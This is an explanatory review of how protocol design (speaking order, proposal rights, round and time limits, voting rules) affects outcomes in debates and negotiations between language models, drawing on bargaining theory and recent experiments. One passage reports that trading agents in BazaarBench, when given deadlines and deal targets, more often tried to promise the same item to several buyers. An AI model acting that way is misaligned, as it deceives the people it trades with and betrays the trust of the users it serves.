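# How protocol order and agenda control shape outcomes when AI models debate and negotiate

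## What a protocol fixes, and what counts as merit

A protocol is the set of rules that determine who acts when, who may propose, how an exchange ends and what happens if it fails. When developers set several language models to argue over a question, or to bargain over a contract for different owners, the models need a protocol, even if the developers just use the first one they find. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) expected machines to need "interaction rules" for reaching agreements, and warned that crude rules would lead to wrong decisions that harm the people relying on them. Mohammad (2025), in *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, defines a protocol as "who can do what when". He complains that researchers have put most of their effort into strategies for one familiar protocol, haggling, and little into comparing protocols.

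That neglect matters only if the result depends on the rules and not just on the merits. Merits are what would decide the outcome if position gave no advantage: the correctness of an answer, the quality of an offer, or the total gain from a deal.

### Three models and one answer

*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) describes a debate among three models about which criterion engineers use to pick a key's profile dimensions from the standards. A key is the small metal piece that locks a gear to its shaft. The question was multiple-choice, and the correct answer was B, the diameter of the shaft. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a light Google model, spoke first and second, and both chose H, the thickness of the key. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash spoke third. It had answered B when asked alone, but after reading the other two answers it chose H without mentioning B. All three models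 stayed on H to the end.

The experimenters also ran the debate with a prompt telling the stronger model to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer. This time the stronger model held to B, and the two weaker models switched to B in the second round. The group could therefore reach the right answer, though that answer never came up under the plain protocol. This is a single trace, picked as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such things happen.

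Before any model produces a word in an exchange like this, somebody has to fix seven things:

- The order of turns, and with it who sees what. The three models above spoke in a fixed circle, each reading everything said so far. The software framework that Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, built for such discussions also has a format in which each agent sees only the previous answer, and another in which all agents answer independently and then receive everyone's answers at once. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a simulated jury, a separate model picks the next speaker, under a rule that keeps giving one designated dissenter the floor.
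- The right to propose. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, has one language model play three representatives who must sign a single deal. One of them may request a plan, but only another may put a plan to the vote.
- The right to amend. Nobody in Ali's game can alter the offer. In haggling, which researchers call the alternating offers protocol, a party that rejects an offer may answer with its own.
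- The round limit. Xu and colleagues stop after four rounds. The jury has a cap of 150 turns and stops sooner if three votes in a row change nobody's mind.
- The disagreement point, meaning what each party receives without an agreement. In Ali's game it is a known payoff for each group, and in the jury it is a hung verdict.
- The voting rule. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate on legal questions, demands unanimity at first and settles for a supermajority at the turn limit.
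- Who writes the final text. Under Kaesberg's consensus rules the last agent writes the answer once enough agents agree. Under his judge rule a new agent reads all the answers and writes its own.

These choices interact. In Kaesberg's framework, if agents vote and still have no winner at the round limit, the first agent's solution stands; if they seek consensus, the last agent drafts the result. A developer choosing between voting and consensus is therefore also choosing, probably without meaning to, whether to favour the first or last speaker. *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (2026) studies agents with different teaching roles that choose how to respond to a student. With the roles and student tasks held fixed, changing the voting rule altered how often the group fell back on a default and which role's proposal won. The order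 of the votes alone can also determine the winner when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Three kinds of exchange

"Debate" covers two different arrangements, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) separates. In one, debate towards a shared answer, models discuss a question in rounds and then vote, as in the example of the key. Merit here is correctness, which experimenters measure against an answer key.

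In the other arrangement, the debaters argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge decides. Both the answer under discussion and the judge's verdict on it can then be right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues score the verdict by whether the judge labels a proposed answer correctly, and they use only programming problems and logic puzzles because a program can check the truth there. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give a more general measure, the distance between the winning answer and the truth. For many questions that distance is 0 or 1. For a question such as which restaurant to visit, it could be how dissatisfied the diner would be, so a judge debate can have better and worse answers without having one correct answer.

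Negotiation, the third kind, has no correct answer, so a split of 70 to 30 is not an error. We can still judge the surplus, meaning the total gain over the disagreement point, and how the parties share it. Mohammad scores a protocol on whether every party does at least as well as without a deal, whether the parties find a deal when a good one exists, how close the deal comes to one where no party could gain without another losing, how fair it is, and how large the summed gains are.

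These measures can disagree. In one of Ali's games the three groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if the vote failed. The second representative requested a plan paying 51, 58 and 60, a total gain of 44. The first, who controlled the ballot, offered 77, 33 and 71 instead. That plan has the larger total gain, 56 points, but it leaves the second group nine points worse off than no deal. The rule was unanimity, the second representative voted no, and everyone received the fallback. By summed gains the offer was the best plan available; by the standard that nobody should lose, the request was better. Anyone who holds that procedure defeated merit in a negotiation has to say which merit. (In this game the result was poor on either count, since nobody gained anything.)

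### A split of 100 points

Negotiation does have a theoretical benchmark, which is what two players would do if each cared only about its own points and foresaw the other's moves. Backward induction finds this benchmark by solving the game from the last move to the first.

The ultimatum game is the shortest case. A proposer offers a division of 100 points, in whole numbers. If the responder accepts, both collect their shares; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Since refusing yields zero, the responder accepts any offer of at least 1 point. The proposer foresees this, offers 1 and keeps 99. If the responder, being indifferent, would also accept zero, the proposer keeps all 100. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) gives the same solution for a stake of any size.

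The proposer's 99 points come entirely from the protocol. If the two players exchange roles, the one who got 99 points gets 1. If the responder receives 30 points after refusing, the lowest offer it will accept rises to 31. If the responder can make a counter-offer in a second and final round, the responder gets the 99 points, provided that points lose no value through delay. The players divide the same 100 points in every version.

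In experiments, people offer more than the theory predicts, and responders reject some offers. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and that responders rejected 16% of offers. When a responder accepts an average offer, the proposer gets 60 points and the responder gets 40, so swapping roles changes each player's payoff by about 20 points, compared with the 98 that the theory predicts. Proposers still have an advantage, but it is much smaller than it would be against a responder who accepts anything above zero, and each rejection leaves both players with nothing.

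Language models fall somewhere between human behaviour and the theoretical solution. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that in several studies models rejected low offers much as people do, unless they were instructed to act as pure maximisers, and that the match with human behaviour varied with the model and the prompt. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which reviews fifteen comparisons of models with people, includes an ultimatum experiment in which stronger reasoning moved play away from the human results and towards the theoretical solution. If that result holds generally, the right to propose becomes more valuable as models improve, but one experiment is weak evidence for this.

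### The swap test

Researchers can measure how much a rule matters by changing only the rule, with the models and subject held fixed, and recording how far the outcome moves. They can then keep the rule and change the model, or the quality of the option under discussion, to see how the two shifts compare. For example, a five-point effect of speaking order is large if a better model adds two points, but not if it adds thirty.

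Part of a protocol may have no measurable effect on the outcome. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttal rounds from their debates and found no measurable change in the judge's performance, whereas adding a critic had raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings.

Kovařík and Carey give a theoretical reason for reversing the order in particular. In their simplest model, two debaters take turns revealing true facts, and a judge updates on each fact. Going second never hurts, because the second debater can respond to what the first has revealed. Suppose that skilled debaters could defend any answer between 0.3 and 0.7. Going second can then improve a debater's result by up to 0.4, and since the truth is a single number, at least one of those defensible answers lies 0.2 or more away from it. Their rule of thumb is that if reversing the order makes a significant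 difference, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. A designer can remove the unfairness by drawing lots for the order or by letting both sides speak at once. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment that used simultaneous turns because of earlier evidence that judges may favour the second speaker.

The rule of thumb does not work in the other direction, because a debate can pass the swap test and still fail on the merits. One example, from the class of questions that Kovařík and Carey call unfair, is whether ten switches are all on. Suppose they are, and each debater may reveal five facts. The honest debater shows five switches that are on, while the opponent talks about something else. A judge who gives each unseen switch an even chance puts the probability that all ten are on at 1 in 32. The judge is badly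 wrong, and reversing the order changes nothing.

Xu and colleagues ran experiments that allow both halves of the test. They had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model answer about 800 questions as a team, with the stronger model speaking either before or after the pair. They teamed each of five weaker models separately with two stronger ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more capable Gemini 3 Flash. The table averages the published results over the five weaker models. "Influence" is the share of questions on which the team ended on the stronger model's answer, counting only those where the two sides had given different answers alone and the team ended on one of them.

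| Stronger model | Influence when last | Influence when first | Group accuracy when last | Group accuracy when first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.2% | 72.9% | 61.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.5% | 86.8% | 71.2% | 74.1% |

Moving the stronger model from last to first adds 21 points of influence on average, while replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash adds about 18. Speaking order therefore affects influence about as much as a new model generation does, and Gemini 2.5 Flash speaking first wins more of its disagreements than Gemini 3 Flash speaking last. The comparison between models is rougher, because the two disagree with their partners on different questions. The choice of model matters more for accuracy, where the newer model adds about 10 points and the change of order adds 2.3.

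The two measures differ because changing who wins a disagreement does not always change whether the group is right. Only about 45% of questions count toward the influence figure, so a 21-point shift in it amounts to roughly nine questions in every hundred. On some of those both sides were wrong, and on others the weaker side was right. Kaesberg cites earlier studies in which the discussion format had little effect on task performance, which is compatible with a large effect on whose answer prevails.

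The gap can be even wider in negotiation. In theory, exchanging roles in the ultimatum game moves 98 points from one player to the other and leaves the total at 100. Other rules change both the shares and the total. If two votes had been enough in Ali's game, the same ballots would have passed the offer. The proposer's group would have gained 36 points and the third group 29, while the second group would have lost nine. But a proposer who needs only two votes may well choose a different offer from one who needs three, so a proper swap of rules has to rerun the whole exchange rather than just recount the old votes.

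## Alternating offers: 9,840 supply contract negotiations

In theory, the proposer in the ultimatum game gets nearly everything because the responder cannot make a counter-offer. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what two rational players would do if they could trade offers indefinitely. Researchers use his answer as a benchmark for haggling between language models. *GLEE* (2024), a set of economic games for testing such models, includes a version of his game. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent that computes its offers with his formula and uses a language model only to write the accompanying messages.

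### Rubinstein's model

Two parties, A and B, divide a surplus of 1. A proposes a split. If B accepts, the game ends. If B refuses, B proposes a split in the next round, and the two keep alternating until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Only delay reduces the value of the surplus. Each party has a discount factor between 0 and 1, which is the value now of a payoff of 1 received a round later. A party with a factor of 0.9 loses 10% of its payoff's remaining value with each round, and a more patient party has a higher factor.

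Rubinstein's model has no last move, so we can't solve it by backward induction. We can still solve it because the game looks exactly the same every time A is about to propose. A should therefore ask for the same share, x, each time. B should likewise ask for its own constant share, y, whenever B proposes. A fixed last round changes the analysis.

Let d1 be the discount factor of A, who proposes first, and d2 that of B. If B refuses A's offer, B proposes in the next round and keeps y, which is worth d2·y to B today. So B accepts d2·y and refuses anything less. A has no reason to offer more than that, and keeps the rest:

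x = 1 − d2·y

The same argument applies when B proposes, since A can wait one round and keep x:

y = 1 − d1·x

Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − d2 + d1·d2·x, and therefore

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

Rubinstein proved that this is the only division that rational players can reach. B accepts it in the first round, but the threat of delay still determines the shares.

Suppose A has a discount factor of 0.9 and B has one of 0.8. If A proposes first, A gets 0.2/0.28, or 0.714. If B proposes first, B keeps 0.1/0.28, or 0.357, and A gets the other 0.643. Proposing first therefore raises A's share by about 7 percentage points. If the two swap discount factors, A becomes the less patient party and gets only 0.357 even when it proposes first. The swap lowers A's share by about 36 percentage points, five times the effect of proposing first.

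Going second multiplies a party's share by its own discount factor (0.714 × 0.9 = 0.643), so the first-mover advantage equals what that party loses by waiting one round. The advantage nearly disappears when the factor is close to 1. When both parties have the same factor d, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + d), which is 66.7% at a factor of 0.5, 52.6% at 0.9 and 50.3% at 0.99. At a factor of zero, the first proposer gets 100%, as in the ultimatum game.

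The protocol sets the time between rounds, which affects the discount factors. Suppose A and B trade one offer a week, with weekly discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8. If they switch to one offer a day, the factors per round rise to about 0.985 and 0.969. A then gets 0.684 when it proposes first and 0.674 when it proposes second, so the advantage of going first shrinks from 7 points to 1. Relative patience still matters as much as before. If A and B swap discount factors, A gets about 0.32 in either order. Language models trade offers within seconds, so in theory they should gain almost nothing from proposing first unless their instructions reduce the payoff with each round.

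In theory, the right to answer with a counter-offer matters a great deal. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Information Bargaining* with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, using a random stopping time in place of discount factors. When the same side proposed in every round, that side got the whole surplus. When the sides took turns, ten of twelve deals were equal splits, and in the other two the last proposer got everything. The contrast is large, although twelve runs per protocol is a small sample and the prompts told the model to be rational and self-interested.

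### A contract with hidden demand

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) applied this kind of bargaining to a supply contract. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment, or both get nothing. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller considers the two equally likely. Unsold units are worthless, so the best order is the one at which the next unit has an even chance of selling. That is 80 units when demand is high, with a surplus of about $2,161, and 40 units when it is low, with a surplus of about $961. The parties alternate offers for at most ten rounds, may attach messages, and know each other's discount factors.

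Nine models took part, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the core block, each model negotiated against a copy of itself under every combination of demand (high or low), first proposer (buyer or seller) and four pairs of discount factors. Each model ran each combination fifteen times, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. This design properly tests the effect of proposing first, because it swaps which side does so while keeping the other conditions the same. The other 7,680 negotiations pair different models or change some feature of the set-up, such as whether the agents may talk.

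Because demand is hidden, Rubinstein's formula is only part of the benchmark. Feng, Lai and Lu solved the game in 2015 for when the seller opens, and Liang and Xu derived a matching solution for when the buyer opens. A rational buyer who opens reveals its demand through the quantity it asks for, and the seller accepts at once. A very impatient buyer with low demand must order slightly too little to be believed, since a high-demand buyer would otherwise copy it to get better terms. A rational seller who opens makes an offer that only the high-demand buyer accepts. The low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counter-offer, which the seller accepts in round two. Rational play takes 1.25 rounds on average over all cases.

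The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average. Their contracts captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting for delay but only 66.2% after discounting, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark. The shortfall arose because the models actually delayed, which rational players only threaten to do. The length of negotiations barely depended on who opened, averaging 2.97 rounds when the buyer did and 2.99 when the seller did.

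### The effect of proposing first

Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they proposed first and 52.8% when they proposed second, a difference of 1.3 points. The benchmark shares implied by Liang and Xu's tables are 47.1% and 43.1%, so rational players would have shown a gap of about 4 points. The models showed about a third of this already small effect, even though both agents' prompts included the statement that "the proposer gets a larger share of surplus than the responder".

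The long negotiations may explain part of the shortfall. In Rubinstein's model, the advantage goes to whoever makes the accepted offer, and that is the opener because the other side accepts the first offer. The AI models seldom settled that fast. When both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, only 8.5% of negotiations ended in the first round, so the opener had usually passed the proposer's role to the other side at least once before the deal.

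The contract prices suggest that the near-zero average also hides opposite effects that cancel out. Proposing first cost high-demand buyers about a dollar a unit ($42.89, versus $41.80 when the seller opened) and saved low-demand buyers nearly two dollars ($40.32 versus $42.27). These differences are about 4% and 8% of the gain available on each unit. Given the spread of prices and the number of runs, the low-demand difference is unlikely to be due to chance, while the high-demand difference is borderline.

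The opening offers suggest a plausible explanation. Buyers who opened asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so their first message revealed demand to the seller. Sellers who opened could not know demand and proposed 60.5 units, almost exactly midway between the two ideal orders. A low-demand buyer benefits if the seller learns early that there is little profit to share, while a high-demand buyer would rather the seller didn't know. If this explanation is right, the order of proposals mattered here mainly because it determined when the seller learned about demand. However, this is an inference from averages, and confirming it would take a separate experiment.

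Opening quantities also look much more binding when they come from the buyer: their correlation with the final quantity is 0.91, against 0.16 for the seller's. Most of that gap disappears once demand is held fixed. Among high-demand buyers the correlation is 0.35 when the buyer opens and 0.44 when the seller does; among low-demand buyers it is 0.31 and 0.27. The buyer's opening request predicts the final quantity so well because both depend on demand. (Whether an opening price acts as an anchor is a different matter.)

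### What the 90% for patience means

The discount factors had a much larger effect than the order. The benchmark column below is the observed share minus the deviation that Liang and Xu report.

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share, benchmark | Buyer's share, models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91.4% | 70.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25.0% | 51.3% |
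| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13.1% | 40.2% |

The more patient side generally did better, but by much less than theory predicts. Liang and Xu report that all nine models pulled the extreme cases towards an even split. They divided the explained variation in the buyer's share among patience, capability, buyer type and first proposer, according to each factor's average contribution to the statistical fit. Patience accounted for 90%, capability for 8%, buyer type for 2% and first proposer for 0% after rounding. Adding interactions between the factors barely improved the fit.

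The four factors together account for 15.4% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience alone accounts for 13.8%. The rest comes from things outside the decomposition, including differences between providers and randomness between runs. Patience therefore accounts for about 90% of the explained variation, which does not mean it determined 90% of the division of surplus.

The 90% also depends on which discount factors the experimenters chose. If both sides were perfectly rational and knew the demand, Rubinstein's formula implies that patience would explain 98% of the variation across the same four pairs, and the order of proposals 2%. The choice of pairs therefore nearly guaranteed a figure like this before any model made an offer. With the same players and protocol but three pairs that hardly differ (0.90 for both, 0.90 for the buyer and 0.89 for the seller, and the reverse), patience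 would explain 36% and the order 64%.

The measured effect of patience depends more on which discount factors are tested than the formula predicts. When the buyer's factor fell from 0.9 to 0.7 against a seller at 0.9, the benchmark share fell by 26 points and the actual share by 0.2. An experiment with only those two settings would have found a smaller effect for patience than the overall 1.3 points for proposing first. Nearly all of the measured effect comes from the two settings in which one party had a factor of 0.4 and so lost 60% of its payoff every round. Few real buyers or sellers lose value that quickly during a negotiation between AI models.

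The formula's predictions depend on how fast one party loses value compared with the other, not just on how wide the range of discount factors is. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) lists bargaining games with discount factors of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0, a much narrower range than Liang and Xu's 0.4 to 0.9. But these games allow more extreme predictions, because a party with a factor of 1.0 loses nothing by waiting, and in an unlimited game the formula gives it the entire surplus against an opponent at 0.8.

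### Patience as a line in the prompt

Patience in these experiments is a discount factor written into the prompt. The language model itself doesn't lose money by waiting. Liang and Xu distinguish the discount factor from the firm's real cost of delay, and note that a firm can set the discount factor freely. They also point out that commercial procurement systems typically give their agents contract terms, permitted ranges and fallback rules, but no discount factor.

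They therefore ran 540 negotiations with every mention of discounting removed and compared them with the runs in which both sides had a discount factor of 0.9. Negotiations lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02. The buyer's share rose from 51.5% to 54.1%, which could be due to chance. Without discount factors in the prompt, the effect of patience can't be measured, so these runs have no figure comparable to the 90%.

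A discount factor stated in a prompt may not affect a model the way real impatience affects a rational player. In theory, high-demand buyers should pretend to have low demand more often when they are impatient. The models did so less often. An automated classifier found this pretence in 9.2% of turns when the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and in 17.8% when both sides' factors were 0.9. The models seem to have treated the discount factor as a hint about how hard to bargain, without working through what it implied for the rest of the game.

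This makes it hard for a firm to know what discount factor to put in its agent's prompt. Liang and Xu tested buyers with a true discount factor of 0.9 against a seller at 0.9, setting the factor in the buyer's prompt to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. According to Rubinstein's formula, a buyer that appears less patient should get less, but for five of the nine models it got more on average. The gain for GPT-4o-mini, one of the older models, was about $278 a negotiation. Sellers with a true factor of 0.9 did best when the prompt stated it accurately, whichever model they used. When their true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did better if the prompt overstated it as 0.9. Picking the best of three settings after seeing the results exaggerates such gains, and both agents could always read both numbers. Nobody has tested what happens when the other side can't see the number, or when both firms adjust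 it at once.

### The models as a rival explanation

The decomposition leaves out one obvious candidate, the company that made the model. When each model negotiated with itself, buyers received the following shares:

| Provider | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 37.9% | GPT-5-mini: 41.9% | GPT-4o-mini: 39.8% |
| Google | Gemini-3-Pro: 53.9% | Gemini-3-Flash: 51.4% | Gemini-2.5-Flash: 44.3% |
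| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 91.4% | Qwen3-32B: 66.8% | Qwen2.5-14B: 52.7% |

These differences are at least as large as those due to patience. The nine models' averages have a standard deviation of about 16 points, compared with 11 for the four patience settings and less than 1 for the two orders of proposing. Without Qwen3-Max, the spread among the other eight models falls to about 9 points. Still, patience is the strongest single influence on the division only among the factors in the decomposition. The provider ranking also stayed the same when the discount factors were removed: buyers got 40.2% with OpenAI's models, 48.6% with Google's and 72.7% with Alibaba's.

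When Qwen3-Max negotiated against itself, the buyer took 91.4% of the surplus. This doesn't show that the model is a brilliant negotiator, because it concedes a lot as a seller. Against the other two companies' flagships, it kept only 27.3% of the surplus when selling, compared with 43.3% for GPT-5.2 and 47.9% for Gemini-3-Pro. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus, while Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to make passive counter-offers based on its costs. Swapping the roles of two flagships changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 points, less than the 34-point difference between the two most extreme patience settings in the same pairings.

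Capability within one family had an effect of similar size. A GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2% from a GPT-5.2 seller, while a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52.3% from a GPT-5-mini seller, so the stronger model did better in either role. This advantage did not carry over between companies, since Alibaba's flagship was a weak seller. Capability had a clearer effect on the total surplus. Flagship models captured 98.9% of the possible surplus before discounting, and baseline models captured 91.0%. In 19.2% of the baseline models' agreements, one side accepted a contract it expected to lose money on, which no flagship did. The order of proposals had almost no effect on how the two sides split the surplus.

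One other protocol change did shift the shares, but only for some models. When Liang and Xu banned messages and allowed only numerical offers, the average buyer's share barely changed, from 53.5% to 54.8%. But the share rose from 39.8% to 64.1% for GPT-4o-mini buyers and from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini buyers, while it fell a few points for buyers using Google's two newer models. An average across models can miss a procedural effect that matters a lot to a firm using one particular model.

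A larger tournament also found differences between models, but its design makes the role of procedure hard to judge. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 price negotiations over the same 600 items, with each of five models playing buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The buyer's average share of the surplus ranged from 11.6%, when Gemini-2.5-Flash bought from o3, to 61.8%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3. Sellers took more than half in nearly every pairing. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a first-mover advantage, but because the seller always posted the opening price, the result could equally come from something else about the seller's role. The seller's share also varied by model under the same protocol. Sellers took 51.5% when DeepSeek-V3 negotiated with itself and 67.7%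 when o3 did.

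## Round limits and the final offer: hiring negotiations against a clock

In Rubinstein's bargaining model, players can trade offers indefinitely, but most real protocols limit the number of rounds. When both parties know which round is last, that round is an ultimatum game, and they can anticipate it from the first round.

### Odd and even limits

Suppose two parties divide a surplus of 1, both have a discount factor of 0.9, and both get nothing if the last offer fails. We can solve the game by backward induction.

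With one round, the opener keeps 1.00. With two rounds, the responder can refuse and then propose last. Keeping everything one round later is worth 0.90 now, so the opener has to offer 0.90 and keeps 0.10. With three rounds, a responder who refuses becomes the opener of a two-round game. That position pays 0.10 a round later, or 0.09 now, so the opener offers 0.09 and keeps 0.91. Every extra round repeats this step. If s(n) is the opener's share with n rounds and d is the common discount factor, then

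s(n) = 1 − d·s(n − 1)

| Rounds | Who proposes last | Opener's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opener | 1.00 |
| 2 | Other party | 0.10 |
| 3 | Opener | 0.91 |
| 4 | Other party | 0.18 |
| 5 | Opener | 0.84 |
| 10 | Other party | 0.34 |
| 11 | Opener | 0.69 |
| 20 | Other party | 0.46 |
| 21 | Opener | 0.58 |
| No limit | Nobody | 0.53 |

The opener also makes the final offer when the number of rounds is odd, and the other party makes it when the number is even. Adding one round to a game of n rounds moves dⁿ of the surplus from one side to the other. With d = 0.9, adding a second round moves 0.90 of the surplus, while adding a twenty-first moves only 0.12.

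The quantity dⁿ is also the fraction of the surplus left after n rounds of delay. The effect therefore fades in long games only because delay shrinks what the last proposer can take. With a discount factor of 0.99, a twenty-first round still moves 82% of the surplus. If delay doesn't shrink the surplus, the effect never fades, and the last proposer gets everything however long the game is.

So patience preserves the advantage of proposing last when rounds are limited, even though it weakens the advantage of proposing first in an unlimited game. If language models' prompts include no penalty for delay, a known round limit should in theory give nearly the whole surplus to whoever proposes last. A designer can avoid this by hiding the limit or by ending talks at a random time, as Lin and colleagues did.

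### A job package in four to six minutes

Many negotiations have a time limit instead of a round limit, so nobody knows in advance who will make the last offer. That depends on how long each side talks. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) studies such negotiations using two copies of a model, one playing a hiring manager and the other a job candidate.

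The manager and the candidate negotiate seven issues, including salary, vacation and start date, and each has a private table of how many points each outcome is worth. Their interests conflict on some issues, such as salary, and both want the largest training budget. They can also trade issues they value differently. The start date is worth up to 4,000 points to the manager and 1,200 to the candidate, while vacation is worth up to 1,200 to the manager and 4,000 to the candidate. At each turn, an agent writes a message and may propose a package, which the other can accept, counter or reject by leaving for an outside option worth 4,500 points.

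The pair has 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message uses up time as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute. The agents know this rule but have no clock. In one condition, they learn only the total time, at the start. In the other, every message comes with the remaining time, such as "137 seconds left".

GPT-5.1-chat-latest was the model behind ChatGPT when the experiment began. With this model, 12 of 300 pairs reached a deal when they were told the deadline only once, compared with 97 of 300 with the countdown. At the longest deadline, the deal rate rose from 11% to 56% with the countdown.

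The countdown hardly changed the offers, but it made the two sides more willing to accept them. The last package offered was worth 19,476 points to the two sides together without the countdown and 19,454 with it. The two outside options add up to only 9,000 points, so a pair that ran out of time typically gave up a joint gain of more than 10,000. After adjusting for the deadline and for how much an offer gave its recipient, Sehgal and colleagues found that the odds of acceptance were 6.38 times higher with the countdown. An extra 1,000 points for the recipient roughly doubled the odds. By that measure, showing the time left raised the odds of acceptance as much as giving the recipient about 2,650 more points, which is more than two steps on the salary scale.

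With a limit of 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 turns and no clock, between 98% and 100% of the same model's pairs reached a deal, and the five failures all came from an agent choosing its outside option early. Pairs with a time limit and no countdown exchanged 6.7 messages on average, so most had more than the five turns that were enough for a 99% deal rate. The two kinds of limit differ in other ways, since a longer message takes more time but no more turns. Still, the model could clearly negotiate this package in the number of turns available.

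The effect also does not depend on the simulated speaking speed. With no speaking delay and a 30-second deadline, the countdown raised the deal rate from 1% to 84%. With deadlines of 120 seconds or more, every pair agreed with or without the countdown. In a second, harder scenario about hiring an animator, deals were so rare (at most 5%) that the comparison provides little evidence.

### Countdowns, reminders and mental clocks

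An agent might fail because it loses track of the time or because it forgets there is a deadline. Sehgal and colleagues first replaced the countdown with a fixed reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency. Agents closed more deals with this reminder than with the countdown, even though it contained no information about the time, so not knowing the exact number of seconds left was evidently not their main problem.

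In May 2026 they ran two follow-ups. In one, they repeated the original time limit at every turn. In the other, they told agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before acting. Each follow-up had its own new comparison groups because results for the same model had drifted over the months. The table gives deal rates over all three deadlines, each based on 300 negotiations.

| Model | Follow-up | Deadline stated once | Follow-up instruction | Countdown |
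|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Limit repeated | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Limit repeated | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Limit repeated | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Own estimate | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Own estimate | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Own estimate | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Developers can't assume that a fix for one model will work for another. Repeating the limit helped two models a little. Telling models to estimate the time worked better than the countdown for GPT-5.1-chat-latest but slightly worsened GPT-5-mini's results. Without the speaking delay, GPT-5-mini pairs given that instruction reached a deal only 21% of the time at 240 seconds, compared with 98% for pairs told the deadline once.

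The original experiment covered ten model configurations, and the countdown made a statistically clear difference in five of them. GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, did best, closing 44.7% of deals without the countdown and 72.0% with it. It closed more deals without the countdown than GPT-5.1-chat-latest did with it, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the form of the deadline. Some newer models had time for only a few messages. GPT-5.1 wrote about 216 words per message, or 86 seconds of simulated speech, and sent fewer than three messages per negotiation. GPT-5 spent its time reasoning and sent about 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never closed more than 3.7% of deals at any reasoning setting. Sehgal and colleagues attribute this to weak negotiating, though its long messages also left it only three or four turns. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off,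 the countdown made almost no difference (31.3% and 31.7%).

For several models, then, whether the agents reach a deal depends on the form of the limit. We can't tell from the experiment which side gains from the deadline, because both agents always received the same information about time and the published payoffs add the two sides together. A natural next test would be to give the countdown only to the manager.

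### Deals under pressure, and who profits

Models that close nearly every possible deal can still differ widely in how much they gain. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain over prices with the same simulated opponents for up to ten rounds. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the possible deals and won 52% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and won 69%. The study balanced who opened and kept the round limit fixed, so this difference comes from the models.

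Pressure to close can also produce bad deals. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace where agents trade for their users. Adding deadlines and transaction targets to the agents' instructions raised the number of committed deals from 1,457 to 1,921. It also made every model tested try more often to promise the same item to several buyers. Because the deadlines and targets were added together, we don't know which of them caused this.

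One experiment, *SCARCE* (2026), did give agents unequal deadlines. Its coding agents had 10 to 25 minutes per task and bid for time slots. In the early runs, agents with less time bid more aggressively, which weakened their position by making time more expensive for them. In later runs they bid less than the others and asked for less time. The traces suggest that they had learned to recognise tasks they could no longer finish, so an early deadline became a reason to drop out.

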